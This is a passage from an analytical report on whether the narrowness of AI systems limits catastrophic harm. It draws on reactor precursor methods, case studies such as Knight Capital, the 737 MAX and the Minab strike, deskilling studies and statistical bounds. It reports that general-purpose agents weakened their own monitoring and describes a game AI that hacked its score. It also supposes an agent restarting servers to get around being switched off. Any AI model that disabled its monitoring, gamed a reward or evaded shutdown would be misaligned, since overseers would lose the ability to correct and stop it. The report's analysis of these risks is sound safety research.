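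Faults can also stay hidden for decades. Half of the faulty conditions that became precursors between 1997 and 2004 had begun before 1997. Some of the worst, at the Point Beach and D.C. Cook plants, had existed since construction. These plants had run for decades without core damage while relying on a backup system that might not have worked.

Even compulsory reporting has gaps. According to the NRC, plants don't usually have to file a report when one of several identical backups fails. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out internal fires or floods, so analysts have to estimate those risks separately.

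The method has lasted because reactors change slowly. A pump failure in 1995 is good evidence about a similar pump in 2005. The program is still running, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June.

### Could anyone do this for narrow AI?

Driverless cars are probably the best candidate for this kind of estimate. Suppose a company finds that its cars drove past stopped school buses 20 times. If a child steps into the road in one of every 50 such events, and the car fails to brake for the child one time in 100, the expected number of collisions with a child across the 20 events is 20 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.004. The company could use video to estimate how often children step into the road and tests to estimate how often the car fails to brake.

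But the company would have to find all the events and repeat the braking tests whenever it changed the software. It would also need to know the ways such a collision can happen. Engineers can draw up a reasonable list for a car near a bus, but making one would be much harder for a trading program that affects thousands of other programs. There have been many thousands of tiny flash crashes, and nobody has a good model of how likely each was to become a large one.

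The remaining defenses must also have failure rates that someone can measure. The FAA's similar forecast for the 737 MAX went wrong mainly because it had no measured failure rate for the pilots. Learning systems add a further difficulty. A program that searches for ways around its limits may make a safeguard more likely to fail, whereas the weak lid at Davis-Besse did not make the sump more likely to clog. Multiplying the usual failure rates for such a program would then give far too low a probability of an accident.

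Public AI incident databases can't fill these gaps yet. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts near misses as well as harm, but it relies heavily on news stories. Journalists hear about a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance but rarely about a faulty command that an internal check stopped. Entries also usually lack what an analyst would most need, such as which safeguards remained and how much the system had operated without trouble.

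Researchers have started to ask for better records. Kroll and colleagues want AI organizations to learn about their systems from near misses and to rehearse their responses. They point to protected reporting in aviation and medicine. American pilots, for instance, can report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA program, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Kroll and colleagues also note that large technology companies already investigate outages of their online services in a similar way. So the skills exist in the industry, though a company has a commercial reason to prevent outages and may have less reason to look for harm to other people.

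Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how trust in a system can exceed the evidence for it, a gap they call "calibration debt". Each satisfactory use makes people rely on the system a little more, and severe failures are too rare to correct this overreliance. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, but NASA's experience with foam fits it well. They recommend that AI systems record every action they take, including the evidence used, how uncertain the system was and which rule allowed the action. An analyst could use these records to reconstruct a near miss, provided the company kept them and allowed access to them.

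Liability law affects whether companies will keep records of near misses. Where a victim has to prove carelessness, these records are dangerous to the company because they show that it knew about the problem. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't need that proof, so the records do less damage in court, though they could still support a claim for punitive damages. They can also help the company avoid accidents it would have to pay for. A safe harbor that returns narrow systems to fault-based liability could therefore discourage companies from keeping the records that would show whether those systems are safe, unless the law also requires or protects the reports.

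## What stopped the harm in each case

The NRC's method needs failure rates that nobody has for trading programs, missile batteries or computer worms. But we can still ask a rougher version of the same question: would the harm have grown if one of the things that limited it had been missing and everything else had stayed the same?

The table applies this test to cases in which a narrow system failed or did harm. It leaves out the space shuttles and the reactors, where the main failures were in hardware and human judgment. The threshold comes from the strict liability bill by Tsalidis. Besides narrowness, backstops, modest ability and luck, the table lists limited reach for some cases, meaning that the system controlled too little to do more harm. Limited reach is separate from modest ability because a crude system can still control a lot. MCAS was very crude, yet Boeing let it move the stabilizer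 of a full airliner. The example of the grid program counted limited reach as part of modest ability because owners tend to give weak systems little to control.

| Case | Harm | Passes threshold? | Software | What ended it | Main limits on the harm, largest first | Role of narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | About $1 trillion in share value, mostly regained within minutes | Arguable | Conventional | A five-second pause in futures; traders' return in shares | Engineered backstop, human backstop, modest ability | Some |
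| Knight Capital | Over $460 million | No | Conventional | Staff stopped the router | Human backstop, modest ability | Some |
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 deaths | No | Conventional | An order requiring approval for each shot | Luck, human backstop | Some |
| Molniya drone | 3 deaths | No | AI, reportedly | The drone exploded | Limited reach, modest ability | Little |
| Lavender | Unknown share of many deaths | Unresolved | AI | Not established | None clear | Little |
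| WannaCry | Over 200,000 computers affected | Unclear | Conventional | A researcher registered a web address | Luck, human backstop, modest ability | Little |
| NotPetya | About $1.7 billion at four companies alone | Yes | Conventional | Few vulnerable machines remained within reach | Modest ability | Little |
| 737 MAX | 346 deaths | Yes | Conventional | Regulators grounded the fleet | Human backstop | None |
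| Uber and Cruise | One person killed, one dragged | No | AI | Uber's car had already hit the victim; Cruise's stopped when a wheel slipped | Limited reach | Little |
| Robodebt | A$1.76 billion in false debts, at least 3 suicides | Probably not | Conventional | Court cases and legal advice | Human backstop | None |
| Therac-25 | 6 overdoses, 3 deaths | No | Conventional | Regulators intervened and AECL added hardware protection | Limited reach, human backstop | Little |
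| Ariane 5 | One uncrewed rocket | No | Conventional | The rocket broke up and its self-destruct system fired | Luck, engineered backstop | None |

These entries are judgments, and another reader might well rank the limits differently, but it would be hard to argue that narrowness was the main limit in any row. People at least helped stop the harm in seven of the twelve cases, though in four of those they acted only after someone had died. Both clear catastrophes came from conventional software, which the bill excludes.

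### Removing one factor at a time

To test whether narrowness stopped the harm, we should compare the narrow system with one that can do many other kinds of thing but is no better at the original task. If we instead imagined a general-purpose system that was also better at that task, we couldn't tell whether its breadth or its ability made the difference.

The test can also miss safeguards that overlap. Buyers might have ended the Flash Crash without the five-second pause, and the pause might have worked with fewer buyers. If either was enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both look useless unless we remove them together. Nobody can give each factor a percentage of the credit either, because two factors may both be necessary, in which case each deserves full credit.

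Kroll and colleagues would probably object to separating the factors at all. They argue that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, including its people and organizations, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. That's a good reason not to design a safety system by examining one factor at a time, but the test doesn't assume that the factors are independent. If narrowness helps only by making a human backstop work, removing either one increases the harm.

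### Knight Capital, where narrowness mattered

Without Knight's staff, the harm would certainly have grown. The firm's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $150 million a minute. At that pace they would have reached about $58 billion by the end of the trading day, and the loss would have been about $4 billion, though other firms would probably have refused to deal with Knight long before then.

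Removing the engineered backstop changes nothing, because Knight didn't have one that worked.

The effect of making the router modestly more capable depends on the improvement. A router with a subtler fault could have lost money in ways that looked like ordinary trading, and staff might have needed days to notice, but one that could check its own results would have stopped almost at once. Luck probably mattered mostly afterward, in the prices Knight got for the shares it had to sell.

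Knight's router could only send orders, so disconnecting it ended the trading. A general-purpose agent that made the same mistake about which orders were complete could have kept trading if it had been told to fill the customers' orders and given the same access as one of Knight's engineers. When a technician disconnected a server, the agent could have started another one or sent the orders by a different route. It wouldn't have to be hostile to do this, because both are ordinary ways of finishing a job when a machine goes down.

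A more general system could also have helped, since an agent that read the 97 warning emails might have found the error before the market opened. But once trading began, Knight's only working safeguard was the ability to switch the router off. A system that could get around being switched off would probably have made the loss bigger.

### The 737 MAX, where it did not

If MCAS had also been able to plan routes and manage fuel, but had relied on the same single sensor and had the same control over the stabilizer, a false reading would have produced the same nose-down movements, and the same two aircraft would have crashed. The added abilities would not have increased the harm, because one narrow task was already enough to destroy an airliner.

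On the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain saved the aircraft by switching off the electric trim. A more general system might have had another way to push the nose down. But then the aircraft would have crashed on that flight instead of the next one, and the total number of deaths would have been similar.

According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the same subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for the MAX. They write that the MAX version had key differences, which pilots didn't know about. The function was narrow in both aircraft, so its narrowness can't explain why it did well in the tanker and caused two crashes in the MAX.

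The effects of the other factors are clearer. Without the pilots, the earlier flight would have crashed too. FAA staff expected about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet without the grounding and the repair that followed. No automatic limit stopped MCAS from repeating its movements. Better software could have caught the bad sensor, and then fewer people would have died, which is the opposite of what the argument about weak systems predicts.

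### Why narrowness can make a backstop work

The Knight case suggests the strongest argument for narrowness, which is that it can make other safeguards reliable, though it rarely prevents harm by itself. The selling program of 2010 did not plan around the exchange's pause, and a Patriot battery does not look for another way to fire when its officers withhold permission. The possibility of being switched off does not affect how either system chooses its actions. Engineers designing safeguards for such systems have to allow for faults and bad luck, but not for the system working against them. By contrast, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents at OpenAI weakened their own monitoring in 2026 after treating routine coding instructions as permission.

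This advantage doesn't depend on the narrow system being accurate. Knight's router made serious errors with its orders, but it still stopped when staff disconnected it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes a similar point about AI systems in general at the time, describing the harm they do as "limited to power that we put directly in their control".

But the advantage holds only if the system can't affect the safeguard by doing its task. A router that only sends orders can't undo a disconnection, no matter how capable it is, because no order to buy or sell shares can reconnect a server. A price limit, however, responds to trades, so a capable trading program could learn to exploit it.

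Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simple case of this from 2018. An AI built to get a high score in a video game stopped progressing through the game and made apparently random moves, but its score rose rapidly. It had found a bug that let it change the score directly. The system was about as narrow as possible, and it still got around the rules its designers relied on. Narrowness therefore makes a system much less likely to interfere with its power switch than to exploit a rule that its own actions can trigger.

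In most of the cases in the table, we can't tell whether the backstops kept working because the system was narrow or because its ability was modest. A more advanced system with the same task would still be narrow, but it would lose the protection of modest ability.

### Fast enough, informed and present

A system that can't resist being stopped is still dangerous if nobody stops it in time. Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that determine whether operators are likely to step in: the delay between the system's output and its effect, how much of the situation operators can see, how much attention they pay, and whether they can correct the problem.

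If people lack information, attention, time or a way to intervene, having the other three may not be enough to prevent harm. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was at its post and could have waited, but had almost no information except the computer's. Uber's supervisor had working brakes but was looking at her phone. The Ethiopian pilots knew which switches to use but ran out of time. Someone who launches a Molniya drone can't call it back, however closely they follow events afterward.

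Williams and Yampolskiy suggest estimating the delay roughly, as seconds, minutes, hours or days. That is often enough to show that people couldn't intervene in time. If a fault can do unacceptable harm in ten seconds and trained staff need a minute to respond in drills, they can't prevent that harm, although they may still catch slower faults. Staff who respond quickly enough now may also become too slow if the owners buy a faster system.

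Engineered backstops are usually fast and always present, but they can lack information. In the Flash Crash, each firm's automatic pause reacted to that firm's own risk, regardless of how many others were leaving. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* adds that internalizers, firms that normally fill customers' orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange, sent most of their orders to the public market, which was already short of buyers. That June, regulators adopted a rule for the whole market. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the rule required all American exchanges to halt trading in a volatile stock at the same time, so sellers couldn't move to another exchange.

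### Bainbridge's ironies

Human backstops appear in more rows of the table than any other limit, so it matters whether they are getting weaker. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect them to weaken in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants where a computer did the routine work and a person took over when something went wrong.

Manual skills fade when people don't use them, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have only a beginner's skill when it fails. Yet handling a failure usually takes someone more skilled than average, because the process is already behaving strangely. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, experience that later generations would lack.

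People also need time to understand what is happening. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a computer immediately lacks that feel and must act on very little information.

Attention is the hardest part to fix. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good control system can make things worse by compensating for a growing fault until the fault is too large to control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", as Knight's router did.

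Bainbridge's last objection is especially relevant to systems that outperform people. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The owners bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, so Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

### Measuring the loss of skill

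Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies. Colonoscopy offers a more recent way to measure the effect, because doctors perform many examinations and there is an accepted measure of how well they do them, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

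Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Afterward, the appointment date determined whether the tool was used. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

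The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because it wasn't a randomized comparison and the patients in the two periods differed slightly. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain part of the result. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance falls after they use AI.

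In a larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such effect. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a slightly different measure. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

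The two results may be compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the tool, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

The Polish situation is more relevant to a human backstop, because a pilot or grid operator has to take over immediately after relying on the machine, without months to recover. If the effect is real, it would be strongest at that moment.

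Patients can be better off overall even when doctors' unaided skill drops. A review of 20 randomized trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Given the Polish loss of 6 points, patients as a group are better off if doctors use AI in more than about 43% of examinations. This calculation is rough and combines different studies, but a hospital might reasonably accept some loss of skill on this basis. The reasoning is much weaker for systems in which one failure can kill hundreds of people. In those systems, average performance can improve for years while the human operators' skill declines, and the decline becomes visible only when the machine fails.

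A human backstop can also be lost without anyone's skills fading, because owners can remove it deliberately. The US Army cut Patriot crews' training after the Gulf War, Uber stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, and Robodebt removed the officers who had checked each file.

### Practice and automatic limits

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. Practicing fast reactions requires a very realistic simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training should also teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She noted that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get so little real practice. Owners are likely to think the opposite, since training looks like a waste of money when a machine almost never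 fails.

Some evidence suggests that learning with AI doesn't have to damage skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. The less experienced Norwegians didn't get worse either, although some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

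The Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. After the doctors began using AI, they still did about 47% of their examinations without it, far more hands-on work than Bainbridge proposed, yet their detection rate fell. They may have become less attentive without forgetting how to find adenomas. If so, more practice wouldn't necessarily help, and training would have to address attention as well as skill.

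Automatic limits can prevent more harm when a failure is fast. Knight's positions grew so quickly that a working version of its $2 million limit would have stopped the router in roughly one second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions it built up, so a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000 instead of more than $460 million. The limit would have worked without any skill from Knight's staff if two pieces of software had been connected.

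Williams and Yampolskiy suggest a tripwire for systems that might find a way around the rules, which shuts the AI down if it scores much better than expected. This would probably have caught the video game program. It would be harder to use on a system bought to produce surprisingly good results, since a real improvement could also trigger it.

Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working, because people are no better at watching a silent alarm than at watching a quiet machine. A broken automatic limit is also hard to notice, because it looks just like a working one until something reaches it. Owners therefore have to trigger it on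 purpose from time to time to check that it works.

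## What the absence of a catastrophe can and cannot show

The obvious way to defend the argument from the record against NotPetya and the 737 MAX is to count only systems that learn from data, since both catastrophes came from hand-written rules. If we also leave out Lavender and Facebook's ranking algorithm, because nobody has established how many deaths they caused, the record again contains no catastrophes. But it is also much shorter, since learned systems have been in wide use for perhaps fifteen years.

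### Fifteen quiet years

For driverless cars, the zero-event bound was 3 divided by the miles driven. If we use years instead of miles, fifteen years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 3/15, or 0.2 catastrophes a year. So at 95% confidence, the record can't rule out an average of one catastrophe every five years. If only the systems of the last three years resemble the ones a safe harbor would cover, the bound rises to 3/3, or one catastrophe a year.

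Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has gone well in every patient so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, recommends that they look at this upper limit instead of treating the operation as safe because nothing has gone wrong.

The bound rises if we count one or two catastrophes, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 or 6.3.

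| Catastrophes counted | Highest rate compatible with fifteen years | Highest rate compatible with three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | One every 5 years | 1 a year |
| One | One every 3.2 years | 1.6 a year |
| Two | One every 2.4 years | 2.1 a year |

Which row applies depends on definitions. Counting Lavender gives one catastrophe. Counting conventional software but not Lavender gives two, NotPetya and the 737 MAX, or three if each 737 MAX crash counts separately. The exact death threshold matters less. One bill before the Illinois General Assembly sets it at 100 people dead or seriously injured, and another sets it at more than 50 in a single incident. Using either number would not change whether Knight Capital, the Patriots or the Therac-25 count as catastrophes.

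Engineers sometimes express reliability in "nines" (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*). A 90% chance of success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. By the zero-event bound, showing one nine of annual reliability takes about 30 years without a catastrophe, so fifteen years are not enough. Showing two nines takes about 300 years, and three takes about 3,000.

To estimate the rate of catastrophes rather than just bound it, a Bayesian statistician assigns probabilities to the possible rates, called a prior, and then updates them using the record. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, fifteen years without a catastrophe lead to an expected rate of one every 15 years. Another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates and leads to an expected rate of one every 30 years. Statisticians regard both priors as neutral, yet the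 estimates differ by a factor of two.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn about such conflicts and recommend a prior that uses whatever else is known. They also warn that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose a grid has a serious blackout every ten years under its human operators, and a program that could replace them has run elsewhere for fifteen years without one. Anyone who treats the upper bound of one blackout every five years as the program's real rate will keep the operators, although both Bayesian estimates put its rate below theirs.

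### When a few disasters do most of the damage

Counting catastrophes ignores their size, which can vary enormously. Suppose a type of system causes losses of up to $10 billion, and within that range losses ten times as large are still a fifth as common.

| Size of loss | Frequency | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Every year | $10 million |
| $100 million | Every 5 years | $20 million |
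| $1 billion | Every 25 years | $40 million |
| $10 billion | Every 125 years | $80 million |

The true average cost is $150 million a year, and more than half of it comes from an event so rare that most people would never see it in their lifetime. About half of all fifteen-year records would contain no loss of $1 billion or more. Those records would average $30 million a year, a fifth of the true figure. A record with a single $10 billion loss would overstate the cost, because that loss alone averages almost $670 million a year over fifteen years.

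Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. The deaths in this report's cases are about as uneven. A list made in September 2018, leaving out Lavender and Facebook, would have shown about ten deaths in 33 years: three each from the Therac-25, the Patriots and Robodebt, and one from Uber's test car. Within six months, crashes caused by MCAS had killed 346 people. Those crashes still account for about 96% of the total, with the same two cases left out. The percentage means little because the cases aren't a random sample, but the 2018 list would have been very poor evidence of what the following year would bring. Small accidents help predict large ones only if both have the same causes, as with the NRC's precursors.

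### Weighing two explanations

We also can't judge from the bound how far the years without a catastrophe support narrowness as the explanation. For that we need to compare narrowness with a rival explanation. Suppose one view is that narrowness holds the rate of catastrophes to 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. The rival view is that narrowness does little to lower the rate, which is 0.03 a year, or one in about 33 years.

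The formula used for driverless cars puts the chance of fifteen years without a catastrophe at e^(−0.015), or 98.5%, on the narrowness view and e^(−0.45), or 63.8%, on the rival view. By Bayes' rule, we multiply our earlier odds on the narrowness view by the ratio of these two numbers, about 1.5. Someone who started at even odds should now put the narrowness view at about 61%. The absence of a catastrophe supports that view only slightly, because it was likely on either view.

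Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Odds for narrowness against its rival | Probability of narrowness, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen quiet years, as above | 1.5 to 1 | 61% |
| Only three comparable years | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| A hundred quiet years | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Rival rate of 0.2 a year | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| One catastrophe in the fifteen years | 1 to 19 | 5% |
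| Rival view expects trouble only from better systems | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Lowering the first rate makes almost no difference. Even if narrowness made catastrophes impossible, fifteen years without one would favor the narrowness view by less than 1.6 to 1. The starting odds matter much more. Someone who gave the view a 10% chance beforehand should raise it to about 15%, and someone who started at 90% should raise it to about 93%.

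The absence of catastrophes so far is good evidence against alarming predictions. If someone had predicted in 2011 that learned narrow systems would cause a catastrophe every five years, the years since then without one would count heavily against that prediction.

The last row of the table is the most important for a safe harbor. Past systems may have been harmless because they were narrow or because they weren't very capable, and under either explanation we would expect no catastrophes so far. Waiting longer can't show which explanation is right while the systems stay weak. Evidence about particular failures and safeguards can help distinguish them, as can the behavior of narrow systems that have become much more capable.

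### When nobody is left to look

These calculations assume that any past catastrophe would appear in the record. That assumption fails for a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such disasters occur.

Their example assumes that every period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each one. A period therefore has a 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 0.5 chance of no eruption. Among the periods that people survive, 0.05/0.55, or one in 11, include an eruption. Survivors who took that as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already introduced a measure of this kind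 of error, the "anthropic overconfidence parameter". Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar argument about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, and estimated an upper limit on their rate from the ages of habitable planets instead of from humanity's own survival.

Thomas (2024) thinks in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this reasoning leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose the survivors look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. Given that they survived, this history is about four times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% as if it is one in 11. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, the evidence favors the lower rate by about 70 to 1, so the survivors can treat the rate in their record as roughly accurate.

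The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. One objection is that they could never have observed anything else. Thomas replies by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whatever happened there. The Martian, Thomas argues, can treat humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, and a human who knows the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise. Thomas admits that one step in this reasoning is bound to be controversial, because it concerns what people should believe before they know who they are.

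The argument about narrow AI doesn't depend on who is right. A disaster that kills 100 people leaves more than eight billion others who could find out about it. If we change the chance of survival in the example from 10% to 100%, the share of periods with an eruption becomes 0.5/1, which is the true rate, so there is nothing to correct. The dispute would matter only for a narrow system that could kill nearly everyone, such as one that designs pathogens. Even if Thomas is right about that case, humanity's survival so far is evidence only about the systems people have already used.

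### Systems missing from the list

Ordinary survivorship bias is a bigger problem. Thomas illustrates it with a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. The man would have found the same thing if the diet were unhealthy, because he looked only at people who had reached 100.

A survey of the narrow systems now in service has the same flaw. Suppose companies launch 100 systems, ten of them dangerous, and withdraw those ten after minor accidents. The remaining 90 will have an excellent record, but about ten of the next 100 will be dangerous too. The survey would miss Cruise's driverless fleet and Robodebt, along with any system that its developer tested, found dangerous and never released. Researchers could avoid this flaw by listing systems when they enter testing and following them all, as Thomas's man could have done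 by choosing his subjects when they were young.

Withdrawing dangerous systems is part of how society stays safe, so it's fair to judge safety by the record of the systems still in use, as long as dangerous ones continue to be caught early. But companies withdraw systems partly because they fear lawsuits and regulators, and a safe harbor reduces one of those fears. The old record would then come from a time when companies had a stronger reason to withdraw dangerous systems.

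### Failures that stay secret

Some failures in service don't become public. If people learn of only half of all catastrophes, fifteen years without a known one count as only seven and a half, and the upper bound on the rate of catastrophes doubles to one every two and a half years. In most countries it is difficult to hide 100 deaths but much easier to hide what caused them, especially in war.

Evidence about harm from AI can take years to become public. The US military's early AI experiments in Somalia went for years without a public analysis of their effect on civilians, until *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) was published in November 2026. It found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI into its targeting, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The increase doesn't prove that the software was responsible.

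### Has general-purpose AI caused a catastrophe?

The absence of narrow-AI catastrophes supports a safe harbor for narrow systems only if general-purpose systems have a worse record. The most serious candidate for a catastrophe involving general-purpose AI is an American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, also reports at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. Both counts are well above the threshold of 100 deaths.

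The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons for them. There was no account of what any software did in the loss of the F-15s over Kuwait, but Bloomberg's investigation gives one for Minab, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review.

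The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier. Some analysts noticed these changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility, and Maven recommended it for attack. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that Maven had cut the time needed to produce target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had suffered staff cuts, never assessed the site.

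Other sources blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite photos. A slower process without AI might have used the same database and made the same mistake, though it might also have given someone time to notice the playground.

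Claude's part is even less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. In *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played. Amodei added that the use hadn't violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

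That last point would not protect a developer under the strict liability bill. Tsalidis wrote the bill so that victims do not have to prove the absence of human control, and it can apply to harm abroad if the model was available in the state. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and the evidence for that is in a Pentagon investigation whose findings were still unpublished in late October. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that a strike had hit the school, so the time needed to find out what happened does not fully explain the delay.

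If Claude recommended the school as a target, general-purpose AI contributed to the catastrophe at Minab. If a specialized part of Maven did, Minab belongs with Lavender in the narrow-AI record. The same standard should apply to both cases either way, so someone who leaves Lavender out of that record because officers approved the strikes can't count Minab against general-purpose AI.

Minab is therefore unresolved, and no other general-purpose system had clearly passed the threshold by early December 2026. No totals have been published for the autumn's cyberattacks. Deaths linked to chatbots could in principle add up to 100 in a year, but whether a chatbot caused each death would have to be established separately.

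### The same silence on both sides

General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years with no confirmed catastrophe, so their zero-event bound is 3/4 per year, or one catastrophe every 16 months. This bound is looser than the one for learned narrow systems only because it rests on a shorter record, four years instead of fifteen. If an absence of catastrophes were enough to justify a safe harbor, general-purpose AI would have a claim to one too.

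The absence of catastrophes from either narrow or general-purpose AI is slight evidence that the two are equally dangerous. Suppose narrow systems cause 0.02 catastrophes a year. If general-purpose systems had the same rate, the chance of no catastrophe from either kind so far would be about 68%. If they were ten times as dangerous, it would be about 33%. The absence of catastrophes is therefore about twice as likely if the two are equally dangerous, which is weak evidence against the case for stricter liability on general-purpose AI.

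Few supporters of that liability would accept the conclusion, and with good reason. They worry about systems more capable than today's, and they can point to warning signs. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, as saying in November that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". This is one expert's judgment. But someone who accepts that a past without catastrophes is poor evidence about more capable general-purpose systems must accept the same about more capable narrow ones.

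The case for treating narrow and general-purpose AI differently therefore needs other grounds, and a better one is how they respond to safeguards. Knight's router could not get around being switched off, while general-purpose agents have weakened their own monitoring. This evidence comes from near misses and from how the systems work, so it would be just as strong if neither kind of system had a long record.

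### The defender's best reply

A defender can answer that it is too strict to demand proof that narrow systems almost never cause catastrophes, because a safe harbor only requires them to be less dangerous than what people would use instead. If lighter liability persuades a brokerage to buy a program that can only send orders, instead of a general agent with an engineer's access to its servers, the law has reduced the risk even if nobody knows how often either kind of system causes a catastrophe.

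This is a strong reply, and it makes the wide bounds much less damaging. But it also requires the defender to compare systems that do the same job about equally well, as with Knight's router. Sometimes the alternative to a narrow system is no system at all. A company that wants to design pathogens with AI could choose not to, so the fact that a narrow system is less dangerous than a general model that designs pathogens is a weak reason to build it.

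The defender can also argue that the absence of catastrophes in many fields is stronger evidence than their absence in one. Suppose ten fields, such as trading, aviation and power grids, had each gone fifteen years without a catastrophe. Over those 150 field-years, the bound for each field would fall to 3/150, or one catastrophe every 50 years. If the rates of 0.001 and 0.03 apply to each field separately, the absence of catastrophes would favor narrowness by about 77 to 1, instead of 1.5 to 1.

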